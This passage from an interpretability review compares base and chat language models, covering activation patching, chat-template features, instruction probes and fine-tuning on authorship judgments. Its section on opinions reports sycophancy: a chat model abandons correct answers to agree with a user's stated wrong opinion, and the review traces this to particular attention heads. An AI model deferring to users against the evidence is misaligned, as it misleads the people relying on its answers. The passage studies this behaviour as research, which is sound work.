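Changes to early-layer weights can have their effect at late token positions because every layer processes every token. Such a change can alter which information from the text reaches the question's tokens while leaving the text's activations nearly the same. The causal mask makes this possible because it prevents a later question from influencing the text's activations.

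The separation was less complete in the lower half of the network. At some of these layers in Apertus, the text's activations carried about a quarter to two thirds of the authorship change. For negated statements, the effect was largest in OLMo 2, where copying only the statement's activations from the fine-tuned model into the base model after layer 12 transferred 82% of the repair. The largest share transferred in Gemma 3 12B was 45%, compared with 23% in Apertus and 19% in Gemma 3 4B.

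These prompts asked the question before giving the statement, so the statement's activations could reflect the task. When Laubrock put the statement first, its activations in OLMo 2 still transferred 75%. Supervised fine-tuning had therefore changed how OLMo 2 represents a negated statement, regardless of the question. This contradicts the strict version of the hypothesis, that only the use of the representation changes. In all four models, the tokens after the statement carried the repair from about the middle of the network upwards.

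### Template tokens and instructions

In an ordinary chat prompt, the template tokens before the reply occupy the same place as the question in these experiments. Minder and colleagues found that many chat-specific features are active there. They gave the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B the same conversations, template included, and learned one set of features for both models' activations at layer 13. Each feature $j$ has one strength $f_j$ but a separate vector in each model. Leaving out constants:

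$$h^{\text{base}} \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad h^{\text{chat}} \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

A feature looks chat-specific if its base vector is close to zero. But the standard training method penalises long vectors, so it can shrink a base vector to zero even when the base model has the feature. Minder and colleagues removed the penalty and instead limited how many features could be active at once, which eliminated most of these false cases.

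About 40% of the chat-specific features are active mainly on template tokens. One of the remaining features responds to questions about the model's own experiences. Its activation reached 57 for "When were you scared?" and 16 for "When are people scared?" Others respond to false claims by the user or to particular kinds of request that the model refuses.

To test whether the template tokens affect the output, the researchers ran the chat model's upper layers on the base model's activations, keeping the chat model's own activations only at those tokens. They compared the resulting predictions with the chat model's normal ones using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence was 0.239 over whole replies and 0.507 over nine tokens near the start. These results matched or slightly beat those from adding the more chat-specific half of about 3,200 features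 at every position, which had removed half of the divergence near the start of the reply.

Template tokens account for much, but far from all, of the difference between the models. Some of their importance may reflect how poorly a base model represents tokens it has rarely seen. Galichin and colleagues also interpret many differences between base and chat models as old features becoming active in new contexts, and the method cannot distinguish these from new features.

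In *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar division between processing a text and producing an answer about it. They gave Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Qwen 2.5 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical. They trained separate probes to predict the right answer from the tokens of the text and from the tokens of the model's reply. They put the instruction before the text, put it after the text, or replaced it with four worked examples.

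Probe accuracy on the text tokens varied by at most 0.7 points either way across these prompts, compared with 2.2 points on the reply tokens. The text's activations cannot reflect an instruction that comes after it, so the stable accuracy suggests that an instruction adds little to the information they contain about the answer. Instruction-tuned models also resembled their base versions at the text tokens, but had much more information about the right answer at the reply tokens.

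The results for reply tokens are harder to interpret because a probe on those tokens may only detect the "yes" or "no" the model has written. Consistent with this concern, these probes agreed most with the models' answers in the early layers, where a token's identity is usually clearest.

An experiment with blocked attention avoids the problem. Waldis and colleagues found that the models' accuracy fell by 4 points when only the text tokens were prevented from attending to the instruction, and by 58 points, from about 66% to about 8%, when all later tokens were. Random guessing between yes and no would give about 50%, so the models in the second test had mostly stopped answering in the required form. The small drop in the first test is better evidence that the text tokens hardly need the instruction.

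*Verbalizable representations form a global workspace in language models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) identifies a small subspace of representations that a model can put into words. Post-training shapes what that subspace contains.

### Opinions and answer retrieval

Chat models sometimes abandon a correct answer because the user states a different opinion. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) traced this behaviour to separate groups of attention heads. They gave the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B multiple-choice science questions, with and without a sentence such as "I believe the answer is (B)". They used only questions that the model answered correctly without the user's opinion but incorrectly after reading a wrong one.

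At the last token of the prompt, they replaced one attention head's output in the run with the opinion by its output in the plain run. If $\Delta$ is the score of the original answer minus the score of the user's answer, the effect of an attention head is

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}$$

Suppose $\Delta$ is 4 without the opinion and −2 with it. If replacing one attention head's output raises $\Delta$ from −2 to 1, that head accounts for half of the 6-point drop.

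A control experiment swapped the letters of two options, which changes the correct letter without the user stating an opinion. Attention heads from layer 17 upwards had strong effects in both tests, so they seem to retrieve whichever answer the model is about to give. A group of earlier heads mattered only when the user stated an opinion. Replacing the outputs of four of these earlier heads reduced the share of these questions on which the model agreed with the wrong opinion from 100% to 13.5%.

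Both groups already exist in the base model. The ten strongest retrieval heads had almost the same average effect in both models, 0.117 and 0.118. The ten strongest opinion heads in the chat model averaged 0.116 there and 0.051 in the base model. Choosing the heads that are strongest in the chat model exaggerates this contrast. Fitting a line through all the early heads avoids that selection and gives a slope of 1.33, compared with 1.01 for the later heads. Post-training seems to have strengthened an existing response to opinions and left the retrieval of answers unchanged.

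The template confound applies here too, because Chen and colleagues used the same wording for both models, "The answer is (B)", but put only the chat model's prompt in a template. The retrieval heads were unchanged, so the template did not alter every attention head, but it could still have strengthened the opinion heads. Running the chat model without its template would show whether the template or post-training strengthened them.

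### How training examples set the direction

Post-training harmed judgments of authorship but repaired judgments of negated statements. This difference may come from the training data. Laubrock searched the 939,344 conversations used for OLMo 2's supervised fine-tuning and found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true, but none to judge whether an AI had written a text.

Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 of those conversations to test whether examples can determine how a model uses what it represents. Laubrock also trained some versions on 1,994 authorship judgments of German news articles. The labels were correct, random, or based on the stereotype that formal writing comes from an AI. The table shows $d'$ for the models' answers, with the official fine-tuned model for comparison.

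| Test texts | No added judgments | Correct labels | Stereotyped labels | Random labels | Official model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New articles from the same source | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.11 | 0.13 | −0.14 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.35 | −0.06 | −0.54 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.32 | 0.03 | −0.50 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.21 | 0.38 |

Training on about 2,000 correct examples made the model's answers about authorship much more accurate on news and textbooks but less accurate than chance on chat messages. Probes could still decode the authorship of those chat messages, with a $d'$ of 1.32, compared with 1.42 in the base model.

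The model had apparently learned to apply the signs of AI-written news to every text. To check this, Laubrock trained a probe on news in the base model and used it to score the chat messages. The probe's scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the answers of models trained on correct labels, and 0.04 with those of models trained on random labels. Classifiers trained on the words or letter sequences of the same news reached only 0.32 and 0.43. The fine-tuned models' answers therefore correlated with something the base model already represented about news, beyond its vocabulary.

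The experiment does not identify which examples caused the original decline. Without added judgments, the fine-tuned model scored −0.06 on newspaper segments and −0.12 on textbook summaries, while the official model scored about −0.5 on both. The experiment used only 2% of the official conversations and trained small added matrices instead of all the weights, so either difference could explain why the decline did not appear.
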